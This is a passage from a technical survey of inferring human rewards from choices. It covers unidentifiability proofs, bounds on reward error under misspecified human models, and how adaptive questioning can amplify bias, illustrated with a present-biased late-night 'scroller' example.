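For example, suppose the learner can only ask about tonight and is considering two hypotheses. Either the scroller halves later benefits and endorses *w* = 1, or the scroller makes only random errors and endorses *w* = 0.5. The learner gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the first. Both hypotheses predict the same answers to the high-stakes and low-stakes questions, so the odds will still be 4 to 1 after ten thousand questions. The learner may find out a lot about other things, such as which videos the person likes, and its overall uncertainty may fall sharply. But every question about tonight has zero expected information gain about which of the two hypotheses is true, so a rule that maximises this gain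 has no basis for choosing one question over another.

In the earlier calculation with a fixed choice model, the mix of questions determined which reward fitted best, but only because the competing rewards predicted different answers. Equivalent pairs predict the same answers, so no mix of questions favours one pair over another.

The proof requires the selection rule to use no information about the person beyond what is in the record. If the assistant asks its question whenever the person opens an app late at night, the person controls the timing, so each hypothesis must also predict their decision to open the app. A designer who read the person's diary before choosing the questions would also be using evidence from outside the record.

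Whether a learner can identify a reward therefore depends on which planner-reward pairs it considers and which queries it can ask, not on the order in which it asks them. No rule for choosing queries can separate two pairs that predict the same answers to every available query. If the predictions differ on some available query, the learner can tell the pairs apart by asking it repeatedly, and a good adaptive rule will usually let it do so sooner.

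### Adding a new kind of question

The designers can change what is identifiable by extending the list of available queries. Questions about tonight cannot separate the two hypotheses, however skilfully the learner chooses among them, but questions about next Tuesday can. Only a scroller who halves all delayed rewards would answer differently about next Tuesday, choosing scrolling with probability 0.38 instead of 0.73. If the scroller does halve delayed rewards, each answer about next Tuesday adds 0.27 nats on average in favour of that hypothesis, so about 17 answers multiply the odds by 100.

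Even with the new questions, the answers cannot distinguish some explanations. The person might make only random errors but endorse a reward that counts whatever is happening now in full and everything later at half. They would also scroll with probability 0.73 tonight and choose scrolling for next week with probability 0.38. On this account, they are not making a mistake at night, because what they want changes as the moment arrives. The answers to both kinds of question fit this account as well as they fit present bias.

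The learner could ask the person which of their choices they endorse. The reply may be very useful, but it is also behaviour. The scroller might say "sleep" because they mean it, or because it sounds more respectable. The learner therefore needs an assumption about how a person's reward affects what they say, and Armstrong and Mindermann's one-line proof applies to speech as well as other actions.

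Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that watching a user's actions can leave the odds that the user has a bias unchanged, but that deliberately making the user's choices fail can expose confirmation bias.

Looking inside the person's head would be a more drastic step. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same action.

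If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That works only if a variable named "card estimate" represents an estimate based on cards, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in practice we could learn what Alice wants by watching her play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. But they add that interpreting her behaviour this way already requires many assumptions about people.

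### What more environments can resolve

Rewards can be ambiguous even when the person makes no mistakes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers rewards from observed behaviour, and economists do closely related work on people's choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes this ambiguity as a basic challenge in both fields.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of unidentifiability. *Representational unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions lead a rational agent to behave the same way in every environment, mostly because one is a shifted or rescaled version of the other. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment the learner has observed but would lead to different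 behaviour elsewhere.

An agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a location x may care only about x, or it may also like a location y that lies on the way. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one of the rebuilt mazes, the agent heads for y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which shows that it likes y and how much it values y relative to x.

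Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment can eliminate experimental unidentifiability. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent pairs of states to choose between. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the gamble's odds until the agent is indifferent, which reveals the value of that state. Because each experiment tests many states at once, the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

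They also study an experimenter limited to a fixed set of environments. An adaptive rule helps here, and simply picking the most informative environment each time comes close to the best possible result. For agents that choose with some randomness, like a Boltzmann-rational person, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward.

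All of these results assume that the learner knows the planner. If Amin and Singh's procedure were run on a person who always picks the option they value least, it would label their worst state as the best, get their preferences between gambles backwards, and converge on the opposite of their reward. It would need no more experiments than usual, and the person's choices would look consistent. Adding environments would not help, because the person would behave in each one like a rational agent with the opposite reward. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann treat ambiguity about the planner as a third kind of unidentifiability.

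### Objections and replies

The theorem no longer applies once a learner excludes unrealistic planners, and there is good reason to exclude them. Nobody chooses the worst option every time, and a person who came to care more about sleep would presumably sleep more, which the indifferent planner rules out. But the reasons for excluding these planners have to come from outside the observed policy, since every excluded planner-reward pair fits that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. Researchers have tried assuming that people are close to optimal, or that their rewards are known for some tasks.

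Armstrong and Mindermann argue that evolution is not a neutral starting point for inferring the planner. A researcher could explain many biases as efficient uses of a limited brain in our ancestors' environments and work backwards from there, but this assumes that people's goals match what evolution selects for, and they don't. Christiano similarly suspects that the best principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, rather than the goals the learner is meant to infer.

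More accurate predictions do not supply the missing assumption either. Christiano points out that a perfect model of someone's behaviour only lets a machine imitate them. A machine that imitated the scroller perfectly would also stay up until one. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano calls this model of errors "the main affair". He accepts that a simple model of errors can work in a narrow domain such as driving between two places, but doubts it would be adequate for designing a city or running a company.

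Armstrong and Mindermann concede a further objection, that simplicity depends on the programming language. In a language that represents the sensible pair by the single symbol 0, and every other pair by a very long string, Occam's razor would pick the sensible pair. But the language's designer would already have to know which pair was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

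The choice of language matters even for the reversed pair. Suppose a program picks the option with the highest score, where the score is pleasure plus benefit. If scores are rewards in the language, the program describes someone who wants pleasure and benefit and pursues them. If scores are costs, the same program describes someone who dislikes both but pursues them anyway. The two descriptions are equally long, so preferring shorter programs does not favor either one.

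People work out each other's goals all the time, which is the most natural objection to the theorem. A friend would realise within a week that the scroller wants to sleep more, and most of the scroller's other friends would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann do not dispute this, but because the theorem also applies to people, they conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. A post titled *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes this skill from predicting behaviour. People can check a prediction against what someone does next, but they have no comparable test for whether they are right about what that person wants.

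People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Designers who want a learner to recognise mistakes as people do would need to decide whose judgement to use when people disagree.

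## Bounds on how wrong the inferred reward can be

A designer could accept these proofs and still hope to infer a nearly right reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has no information about how people turn goals into choices, whereas a real designer has quite a lot. No model of people will be perfect, but engineers often get good results from imperfect models, and a nearly right choice model may lead to a nearly right reward. Better psychology would then make the assistant steadily more accurate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also consider the alternative, writing that misspecification may be "practically insurmountable" if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

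Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argue for optimism about reward inference with misspecified models in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their learner observes a person's actions and picks the reward that makes those actions most probable under its choice model. The reward depends on one or more unknown numbers, written θ, such as the weights on its features. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. The model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's distribution of actions and the distribution the choice model predicts for someone with the same reward.

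### A tiny model error with a large effect

Their first theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any choice model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every situation and for every reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. According to the theorem, the squared error can exceed half its largest possible value. That fraction seems too high, because a learner that infers the middle of an interval is never wrong by more than half the interval's length, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. The error can still be large, however small the error in the choice model.

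Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones, except that people with θ very close to 0 have a quirk that makes them vastly more likely to choose numbers in a tiny band around 1. If the band is narrow enough, the quirk hardly affects their behaviour overall, so a model that omits it has only a tiny error. But when someone chooses 1, a learner using that model infers that θ is about 1, while someone who knew about the quirk would infer that θ is about 0.

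Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions the learner observed. The construction also depends on continuous actions, where a quirk can be confined to a narrow band. A choice between two options has no such band, so the theorem is of little concern for a learner that asks people to choose between A and B.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

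Their second theorem limits the damage. If the person's behaviour and the choice model are both *strongly log-concave* in θ, then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions

The divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters, using the model's predictions for the true reward. Halving this average halves the limit on the reward error.

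The number c comes from the log-concavity condition. For every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The curve can therefore have only one peak, and the action becomes less probable as θ moves away from it. When c is large, actions reveal a lot about the reward, so a modest modelling error cannot move the estimate far.

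Let D(θ) be the average divergence between the person's actual choices and the choices the model predicts for θ. With unlimited data, the learner converges to the best-fitting reward θ̃, which minimizes D. Log-concavity makes D convex with curvature of at least c, so D(θ*), the divergence at the true reward θ*, exceeds D(θ̃) by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ* and θ̃. Since D is never negative, this difference is at most D(θ*). The squared distance is therefore at most 2D(θ*)/c.

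For limited data, Hong and colleagues define the "true" reward as the one a learner with the correct model would infer from the same observations. The bound therefore covers only the error caused by the wrong model, and ordinary sampling error is additional.

Log-concavity can fail even in simple cases, although it sounds harmless. Making chocolate more rewarding, for example, should not make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a counterexample in a grid of nine cells, where θ can be anything from 0 to 10. From the centre, going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. It is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. As θ rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, so its probability has two peaks. The same can happen with any plan that serves one goal when θ is low and a different goal when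 θ is high.

They also work out how much particular biases add to the divergence. One is myopia, which they model as a *discount factor* that is too low. This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The divergence is at most proportional to the error in this factor, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a true discount factor of 0.98, the formula allows a person who acts on 0.97 to diverge from the model by up to 500 nats. A limit that high rules out almost nothing, so evidence that small biases do little harm has to come from experiments.

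### Experiments with simulated and human errors

Hong and colleagues began with three 8-by-4 gridworlds. A simulated person tries to reach a goal worth 3 while avoiding lava worth 0, and can stop early at a waypoint worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner has to infer the goal's value, given that it is between 1 and 4, using a model in which the person plans well apart from random noise.

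The researchers gave simulated people one of two biases and varied its strength. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, so they headed for the distant goal when the waypoint was safer. Others were myopic and settled for the waypoint. In all three gridworlds, the reward error was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

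The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. One set of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and another had not finished learning the game. For each condition, the researchers ran the inference on ten separate samples of 10,000 observations.

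Finally, they recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of choice models, ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation of the real ones. The reward error shrank as the model came closer to the real players, and a small model error never produced a very large reward error.

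These results are good evidence that a learner can cope with clumsiness and mild misjudgement. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, and the players' errors were failures of skill, since everyone was trying to land on the pad. None of the 10 people had a goal that they endorsed but regularly acted against, as the scroller does.

### Which errors each choice model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which kinds of error in a choice model are harmless, rather than how large the error is. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows exactly how the person behaves. An error is harmless if the inferred reward still has the same best policies as the true one. Under a stricter test, the two rewards must rank every possible policy in the same order.

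| Choice model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | None | None |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | Any that leave the best actions as the most probable ones | A wrong β only |
| People maximise reward while keeping their actions as random as possible | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

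Boltzmann rationality is therefore much safer to assume than perfect rationality. The person's errors need not follow the logistic formula, as long as, in every situation, the person takes the truly best action more often than any other (or equally often, if several are best) and takes every action at least occasionally.

The scroller chooses sleep 62% of the time when asked about next Tuesday, which passes this test, but chooses scrolling 73% of the time when asked about tonight, which fails it. With two options, the Boltzmann model is unreliable exactly when the person chooses the less endorsed option more than half the time.

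Skalse and Abate also found that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a reward gives 910 points for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. If the discount factor is 0.91, the gain and the loss cancel out, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. A learner that assumes 0.91 would expect the same behaviour with or without this pair, so it has no evidence against including the pair in the inferred reward. But if the person's discount factor is 0.90, the loss counts for only 900 points, and entering the room is worth a net 10 points, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

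*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate had still expected in 2022. The distance between two rewards runs from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For a very wide class of choice models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one, because the payments in the room example can be as large as we like. A small error about how actions affect the world can do the same.

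They also prove that no choice model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a good inference when the person's behaviour departs slightly from the model. Someone with a very weak preference behaves almost the same as someone with the opposite weak preference, so a slight change in behaviour can make the learner confuse the two.

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by squared distance. Doubling a reward changes its numbers but not which behavior is optimal, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but make opposite behaviors optimal. They also point out that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume a unique best fit. They add that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds.

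These objections are fair, but the later results describe the worst case. A learner that prefers simple rewards would have no reason to add a payment of 910 and a charge of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards may remove such examples, as long as the true reward remains a candidate. The two sets of results are compatible because the optimistic theorem's conditions exclude the ambiguity that the room example depends on. Skalse and Abate leave open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of present bias.

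### Applying the bounds to adaptive questioning

Neither group of researchers considers a learner that chooses its own questions. The following points are inferences from their theorems, tested on the scroller.

The bound on the reward error doesn't depend on sample size, so if the average divergence stays the same, the bound is the same after ten thousand answers as after ten. The scroller satisfies the log-concavity condition, so we can calculate the bound. For the high-stakes question about tonight, with *w* anywhere between 0 and 2, c is about 0.106 and the divergence at the endorsed *w* = 1 is 0.462 nats. This gives a bound of about 8.7 on the squared error. Two values in that range can differ by at most 2, so the squared error can't exceed 4 anyway, and the bound is true but uninformative. To guarantee that the learner ranks sleep first, the bound would have to keep the estimate within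 0.25 of the endorsed value. That requires a divergence below about 0.003 nats, and the scroller's is about 140 times larger.

A recent result on active learning has a similar form. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses the environments in which a person demonstrates a task. When the choice model is right, the learner needs far fewer demonstrations. In simulated mazes, 20 actively chosen demonstrations worked as well as 100 collected by taking the mazes in turn. For a person who departs from the model, their bound on the error has one part that shrinks with more data and another that reflects how far the person falls short of their own true reward. They write of the second part that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

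Their proof requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the person's behaviour in every environment. The scroller doesn't meet this requirement, because the value that fits the answers about tonight, *w* = 0.5, is further from the endorsed one than the proof allows, and no single value fits once the learner also asks about next week. The proof is therefore even less reassuring about the scroller than about a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken.

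For a question with two options, the divergence can't be small if the person reliably acts against their endorsed reward. A Boltzmann-rational model never gives the less endorsed option a probability above one half, so if the person picks it 90% of the time, as the original scroller did, the divergence is at least 0.37 nats. Using a model with noisier choices brings the divergence down towards this minimum, but it also reduces c, which loosens the bound. Neither theorem about small departures from the model applies to such a person.

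The divergence may still be small on average if the person acts against their endorsed reward in only a few situations. If someone loses control only late at night, the model might describe them well for the rest of the day. The theorem averages over situations that arise from the person's own behaviour, but a learner that asks questions determines how often each situation arises. The same argument works for questions if we weight each one by how often the learner asks it, provided that these proportions converge.

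With the earlier menu of ten questions, a learner that picks at random has an average divergence of about 0.063 nats at the endorsed value. The adaptive learner asks only about tonight and has an average divergence of 0.462 nats, so the bound on its reward error is about seven times as high. If the questions about next week had the higher stakes, adaptive selection would lower the bound instead.

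*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports a related result for people who are still learning to act well. If they are Boltzmann-rational, an observer can bound the error in the reward it infers, but the bound depends on how often they visited each situation.

Adaptive questioning can also improve the other part of the bound. If the reward has two or more unknown weights, a single question with two options never satisfies strong log-concavity, because some change in the weights always leaves the answer's probability unchanged. The simplest fix is to require curvature only on average over all the questions asked. A good query rule then increases c by asking about weights that earlier questions covered poorly. However, it may also increase the divergence, and expected information gain does not account for that.

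## Simulations of adaptive questioning under a wrong choice model

Adaptive questioning can raise or lower the bound on the reward error, depending on which questions it favours. To see what happens in particular cases, experimenters simulate a person who chooses by one rule and give the learner a different rule. They then compare a learner that selects its questions with one that draws them at random.

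### Two hundred gambles

Sloman and colleagues used a standard task from psychology, in which a person either accepts a gamble or takes nothing. They generated 200 gambles at random, each with a probability p of winning an amount G and otherwise losing an amount L. Their learner assumed a simple version of *expected utility theory*, in which people weight each outcome by its probability:

value of the gamble = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

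The unknown number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much a large sum counts compared with a small one. The logistic formula turns the value into a probability of accepting. The learner began by treating every α as equally likely and updated its belief over 100 choices. Sloman and colleagues scored the learner by how much probability it gave to the person's responses to all 200 gambles, and averaged the scores over 1,000 simulated runs.

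When the simulated people chose according to the learner's formula, the adaptive and random learners both eventually predicted almost as well as the true model, but the adaptive learner reached that accuracy sooner.

In the next condition, the simulated people followed *cumulative prospect theory*, which describes real choices between gambles better. They distort probabilities and count losses up to twice as heavily as equal gains. The learner's formula gives an even chance of winning or losing $10 a value of zero, so the learner predicts that the person accepts half the time, whatever α is. A simulated person in the middle of the range of settings would accept only about a third of the time.

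Asking the questions it calculated to be most informative now made the adaptive learner systematically worse at predicting choices than the random one. The gap was generally wider for people whom expected utility theory described less well, although the relationship was loose.

### How a lopsided set of questions does harm

Fitting a line to a curve shows how adaptive questioning can increase the error from a wrong model. Suppose the answers follow y = x² for x between 0 and 1, but the learner assumes a straight line. Answers at the two ends of the range determine a line most precisely, so an adaptive learner asks only at x = 0 and x = 1 and fits y = x. Its average squared error across the range is 1/30. A learner that spreads its questions evenly fits y = x − 1/6, with an average squared error of 1/180, one-sixth as large. If the learner had assumed some multiple of x² instead, asking only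 at the ends would have done no harm.

Sloman and colleagues ran many simulations of this kind, fitting lines to quadratic curves and quadratic curves to cubic ones. In this setting, the most informative questions depend on the form of the model and not on the answers, so the learner could choose all its questions in advance. Runs with the same model therefore had the same spread of questions, but the bias was larger in runs where the model fitted worse.

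The same lopsided set of questions does more damage to a more mistaken model. They had expected such a model to do harm mainly by choosing worse questions, but that cannot explain this result because the questions did not change. With gambles, the answers also affect which question comes next, so both mechanisms may be at work.

### Why assuming more noise helps, and where it doesn't

Sloman and colleagues then repeated the gamble experiment with a learner that assumed β = 0.1, although the true value was still 1. They report that this eliminated the active learning bias. In a separate classification task, extra noise reduced the bias but did not remove it.

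A learner that expects a lot of noise could be less biased for two reasons. It makes less extreme predictions, which overlap more with what the person does and so reduce the mismatch between model and person. It may also choose questions that happen to cause less bias. Another curve-fitting simulation separated the two by giving the learner that expects more noise the questions that the original learner had chosen. The bias fell by nearly as much as when it chose its own questions, so the milder predictions explained almost all of the improvement. The largest mismatch in these simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85.

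Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that assumes extra noise can conclude less from the same number of answers. When the learner infers a reward from choices, assuming more noise can also change which reward fits best, whereas it does not change which line fits best when a learner fits a line to data.

Suppose the scroller's learner keeps asking the high-stakes question about tonight and allows any *w* between 0 and 2. With the correct β of 1, its estimate settles at *w* = 0.5. If it assumes β = 0.5, it needs a gap of two units between the options to explain why the person scrolls 73% of the time, so the estimate settles at *w* = 0.25. If it assumes β = 0.1, as in the gamble experiment, even *w* = 0 makes the gap too small. The estimate still settles at 0, the closest allowed value, which implies that the person does not care about the next day. In this case, assuming more noise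 moves the estimate further from the endorsed value of 1.

### Choosing questions with the wrong model in mind

Robust experimental design means choosing questions that should still work if the model is wrong. The simplest approach is to mix some random questions in with the adaptive ones, which Sloman and colleagues also suggest. With the earlier menu of ten questions, the adaptive learner asked only about tonight. It would have to choose more than about 83% of its questions at random before the evidence favoured *w* = 1.

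A learner can get more out of a few random questions by reweighting, which means giving more weight to answers to the kinds of questions it asked less often than they will come up later. Reweighting doesn't help a learner that never asks about next week, because it has no answers about next week to reweight.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse where the error comes from and design a selection rule around it. They consider three predictions for each question: the true one, the best one that the model could make, and the one that the learner makes after training. The average squared error then splits into three parts:

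error = misspecification bias + estimation bias + 2 × amplification

*Misspecification bias* is the average squared gap between the truth and the best available prediction, and no choice of questions can reduce it. *Estimation bias* is the average squared gap between the best available prediction and the learner's prediction. *Amplification* is the average product of the two gaps, which is positive when they tend to point in the same direction and negative when they partly cancel. All three averages are over the questions the learner will face later, which may differ from the ones it asked.

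In the example of the line and the curve, the misspecification bias is 1/180. The adaptive learner's line is 1/6 above the best line everywhere, so its estimation bias is 1/36, or 5/180. The amplification is zero, so the total is 6/180, or 1/30. Amplification is always zero when the learner fits a straight line and the best line is defined as the one with the smallest squared error, but it can have either sign in more complicated models.

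R-IDeA multiplies expected information gain by two other factors. One is lower for a question that would make the set of questions asked less like those the learner will face later. The other is higher for a question on which the learner disagrees strongly with another model, trained to fit the same answers while differing from the learner. This disagreement is supposed to show where the learner's two kinds of error add up, which is where a new answer would be most useful.

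The proof for this last factor seems to overlook a sign. If the truth is 1 and the best available prediction is 0, a learner that predicts 10 produces a large disagreement, but the two gaps have opposite signs. The case for the rule therefore rests on experiments.

Tang and colleagues ran three simulations: fitting a line to a curve with 10 questions, locating two sources of sound with 30 measurements, and estimating how a drug moves through the body from 10 blood samples. In the main comparison for each simulation, which used a wrong model, R-IDeA had a lower prediction error than random selection, ordinary expected information gain, and a version that added only representativeness. In the sound and drug simulations, R-IDeA's questions were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness cannot fully explain its lower error. In the line simulation, where amplification is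 zero, the improvement must have come from lower estimation bias.

R-IDeA's gains depend on its weights. It did worse than random selection in the drug experiment when representativeness had little weight, and in the sound experiment when representativeness had a lot. Tang and colleagues leave choosing these weights to future work. A designer could tune them on answers held back from training, but this would again favour whichever weights predict choices best. None of the three experiments involves a person's choices.

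### When the advantage over random questions fades

Moral judgements are a harder case for adaptive questioning, because psychologists disagree on how people make them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, use the example of choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as their age and number of dependents. Their learner assumes people score each patient by a weighted sum of features. In each set-up, they simulate 50 people, ask each up to 50 questions, and check the learner's predictions on 1,000 further comparisons.

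The simulations covered several ways the model could be wrong. Some simulated people used if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50 regardless of their exact age. With many features, the better of two adaptive methods was slightly ahead of random selection after 30 questions, but with few features both adaptive methods did about as well as random selection or worse. For other simulated people, the importance of one feature depended on another. For instance, they cared more about dependents when the patient was young. Adaptive selection helped in these cases only if there were few such interactions compared with the number of features.

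A third group used features that the learner could not observe. As the number of missing features grew, every method became less accurate, and the gap between adaptive and random selection shrank. The scroller's learner is also missing a feature if it ignores whether a question is about tonight or next week.

These results are milder than those for gambles, where adaptive selection clearly did harm. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Keswani and colleagues mainly count how many choices the learner predicts correctly, whereas Sloman and colleagues' measure also penalises confident wrong predictions.

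Keswani and colleagues also simulated people whose preferences changed partway through. With five features, the Bayesian adaptive method usually recovered and overtook random selection. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions based on answers that no longer applied. In a kidney study they cite, many real participants also changed how they weighted the patients' features from one daily session to the next. The simulated people change only once, unlike the scroller, whose choices reverse every night.

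The Bayesian method kept its advantage when people weighed the features consistently but made random errors in answering, even frequent ones, and mostly lost it when the weights varied from one question to the next. Someone whose concern for tomorrow varies through the day is closer to the second case.

### Errors that cancel until the learner selects

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two chatbot replies is better because this is cheaper than asking people. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the judge's preferences differ systematically from people's and the learner selects which comparisons to send to the judge.

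Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for the more polite reply by 10 percentage points when the topic is cooking and understates it by 10 points when the topic is law. If half of the comparisons concern each topic, the errors cancel, and the learner gets roughly the right value for politeness. If the selection rule takes 80% of its comparisons from cooking, the same judge overstates the preference by 6 points on average. Checking the judge against people on an ordinary sample would not have ruled out this problem, because the learner uses a different sample.

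The scroller chooses scrolling more often than their endorsed reward predicts, by 46 percentage points for tonight and 11 points for next week. Both errors favour scrolling, so they do not cancel, and even a random mix of questions leaves some bias. Selecting questions adaptively only changes the size of that bias.

Du and colleagues have the learner estimate people's reward and the judge's bias together. For some comparisons, changing either would have almost the same effect on the judge's answers, so the learner cannot tell the two apart from those answers. Their method, NAOD, discounts such comparisons and selects those that remain informative about people's reward after accounting for the bias. It selects them as a batch, before any answers arrive. The learner also receives a set of human answers, which it treats as correct.

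Du and colleagues tested this on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot replies, with 17 judges and 15 combinations of budgets. The table gives average results for some of the methods. Regret here measures how much a chatbot's behaviour under the learned reward differs from its behaviour under a reference reward, which they fitted to separate human votes.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
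|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Information about the reward, ignoring the judge's bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Selection by entropy, which usually means asking about the comparisons whose outcome is least certain, did far worse than random selection and left the learner worse off than before it asked anything. The other two selection rules clearly beat random selection, so choosing which comparisons to ask about can help even when the judge is biased, as long as the learner models the bias and has some trusted answers.

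NAOD also needs enough earlier data to learn what the judge's bias looks like. In a simulation with 960 new judge answers, NAOD with few earlier examples did worse than the rule that ignores the bias. The two performed about equally when there were as many earlier examples as new answers, and NAOD did better when there were twice as many.

The percentages in the last column hardly differ. Random selection and the rule that ignores the judge's bias are within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other in predicting human choices, but random selection has 74% more regret. A learner's accuracy in predicting choices can therefore be a poor guide to how well a system would act on the reward it has learned.

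### Missing information that questions can supply

A robot that learns from demonstrations may also start with the wrong reward, but adaptive questions correct this well. In Merker and colleagues' work on neglected features, a standard learner assumes that the demonstrators considered every feature. It therefore draws false conclusions about the ones they neglected, such as the distance to a person, and has to use its early questions to correct them.

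The method discards those conclusions before the questions begin, and also assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, have weights near zero. Expected information gain then selects questions about the neglected features without further changes, because the remaining uncertainty is about those features. If the robot wrongly labels a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and is worse off until the answers make up for the loss.

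When the robot also tells people which feature to focus on, they quickly give it information about that feature. But in simulations with one neglected feature, this advantage peaked early and then declined. People who attend only to the distance from the person don't tell the robot how to balance that distance against keeping the mug upright.

These questions work because the simulated people answer them according to their true weights, so the robot can learn about the weights that their demonstrations did not reflect. But the scroller's answers about tonight come from the same process that produced the scrolling.

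### Better predictions of an akratic person

Sloman et al. and Tang et al. score their learners on predictions, as Keswani et al. mostly do. This is a reasonable test if the designer wants to know what someone will choose. But when a person acts against their own better judgment, a method can score better on this test without getting any closer to what that person endorses.

Suppose a designer removes all active learning bias from the scroller's assistant by having it ask questions in the same proportions as it will face them, half about tonight and half about next week. As in the earlier calculation, the assistant settles on *w* ≈ 0.70 and still ranks scrolling above sleep. The average divergence is about 0.065 nats at that value and 0.245 at the endorsed value, so the endorsed value looks nearly four times worse.

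The designer might then let the learner estimate a separate weight for each kind of question. The learner's predictions would match the person's true probabilities exactly. But the weight for tonight (0.5) favours scrolling, the weight for next week (0.875) favours sleep, and neither equals the endorsed value of 1.

Du et al. and Merker et al. do score their learners against a target that some of the data misrepresents. But their learners also have data that follows the target, human votes in one study and answers to questions in the other, whereas the scroller's assistant has only the scroller's own answers.

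## Evidence from people who act against their own aims

The scroller and the people in the simulations are fictional. The earlier calculations matter in practice only if what real people choose differs greatly, and in a consistent direction, from what they endorse.

### A repeatable measure of impatience

Psychologists already use adaptive questions to measure a trait close to the scroller's. *Delay discounting* is how much less a reward is worth to someone because they have to wait for it, and researchers have linked steep discounting to addiction. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, asked people to choose between a smaller sum now and $800 later. The money was hypothetical. Their learner assumes that people value a delayed sum by a hyperbolic formula:

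value today = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The number k is the person's discounting rate. If k is 0.01 per day, $800 in 100 days is worth 800/2, or $400, today. The learner combines this discounting formula with the logistic formula for choices, and picks the immediate sum and delay with the highest expected information gain for each question.

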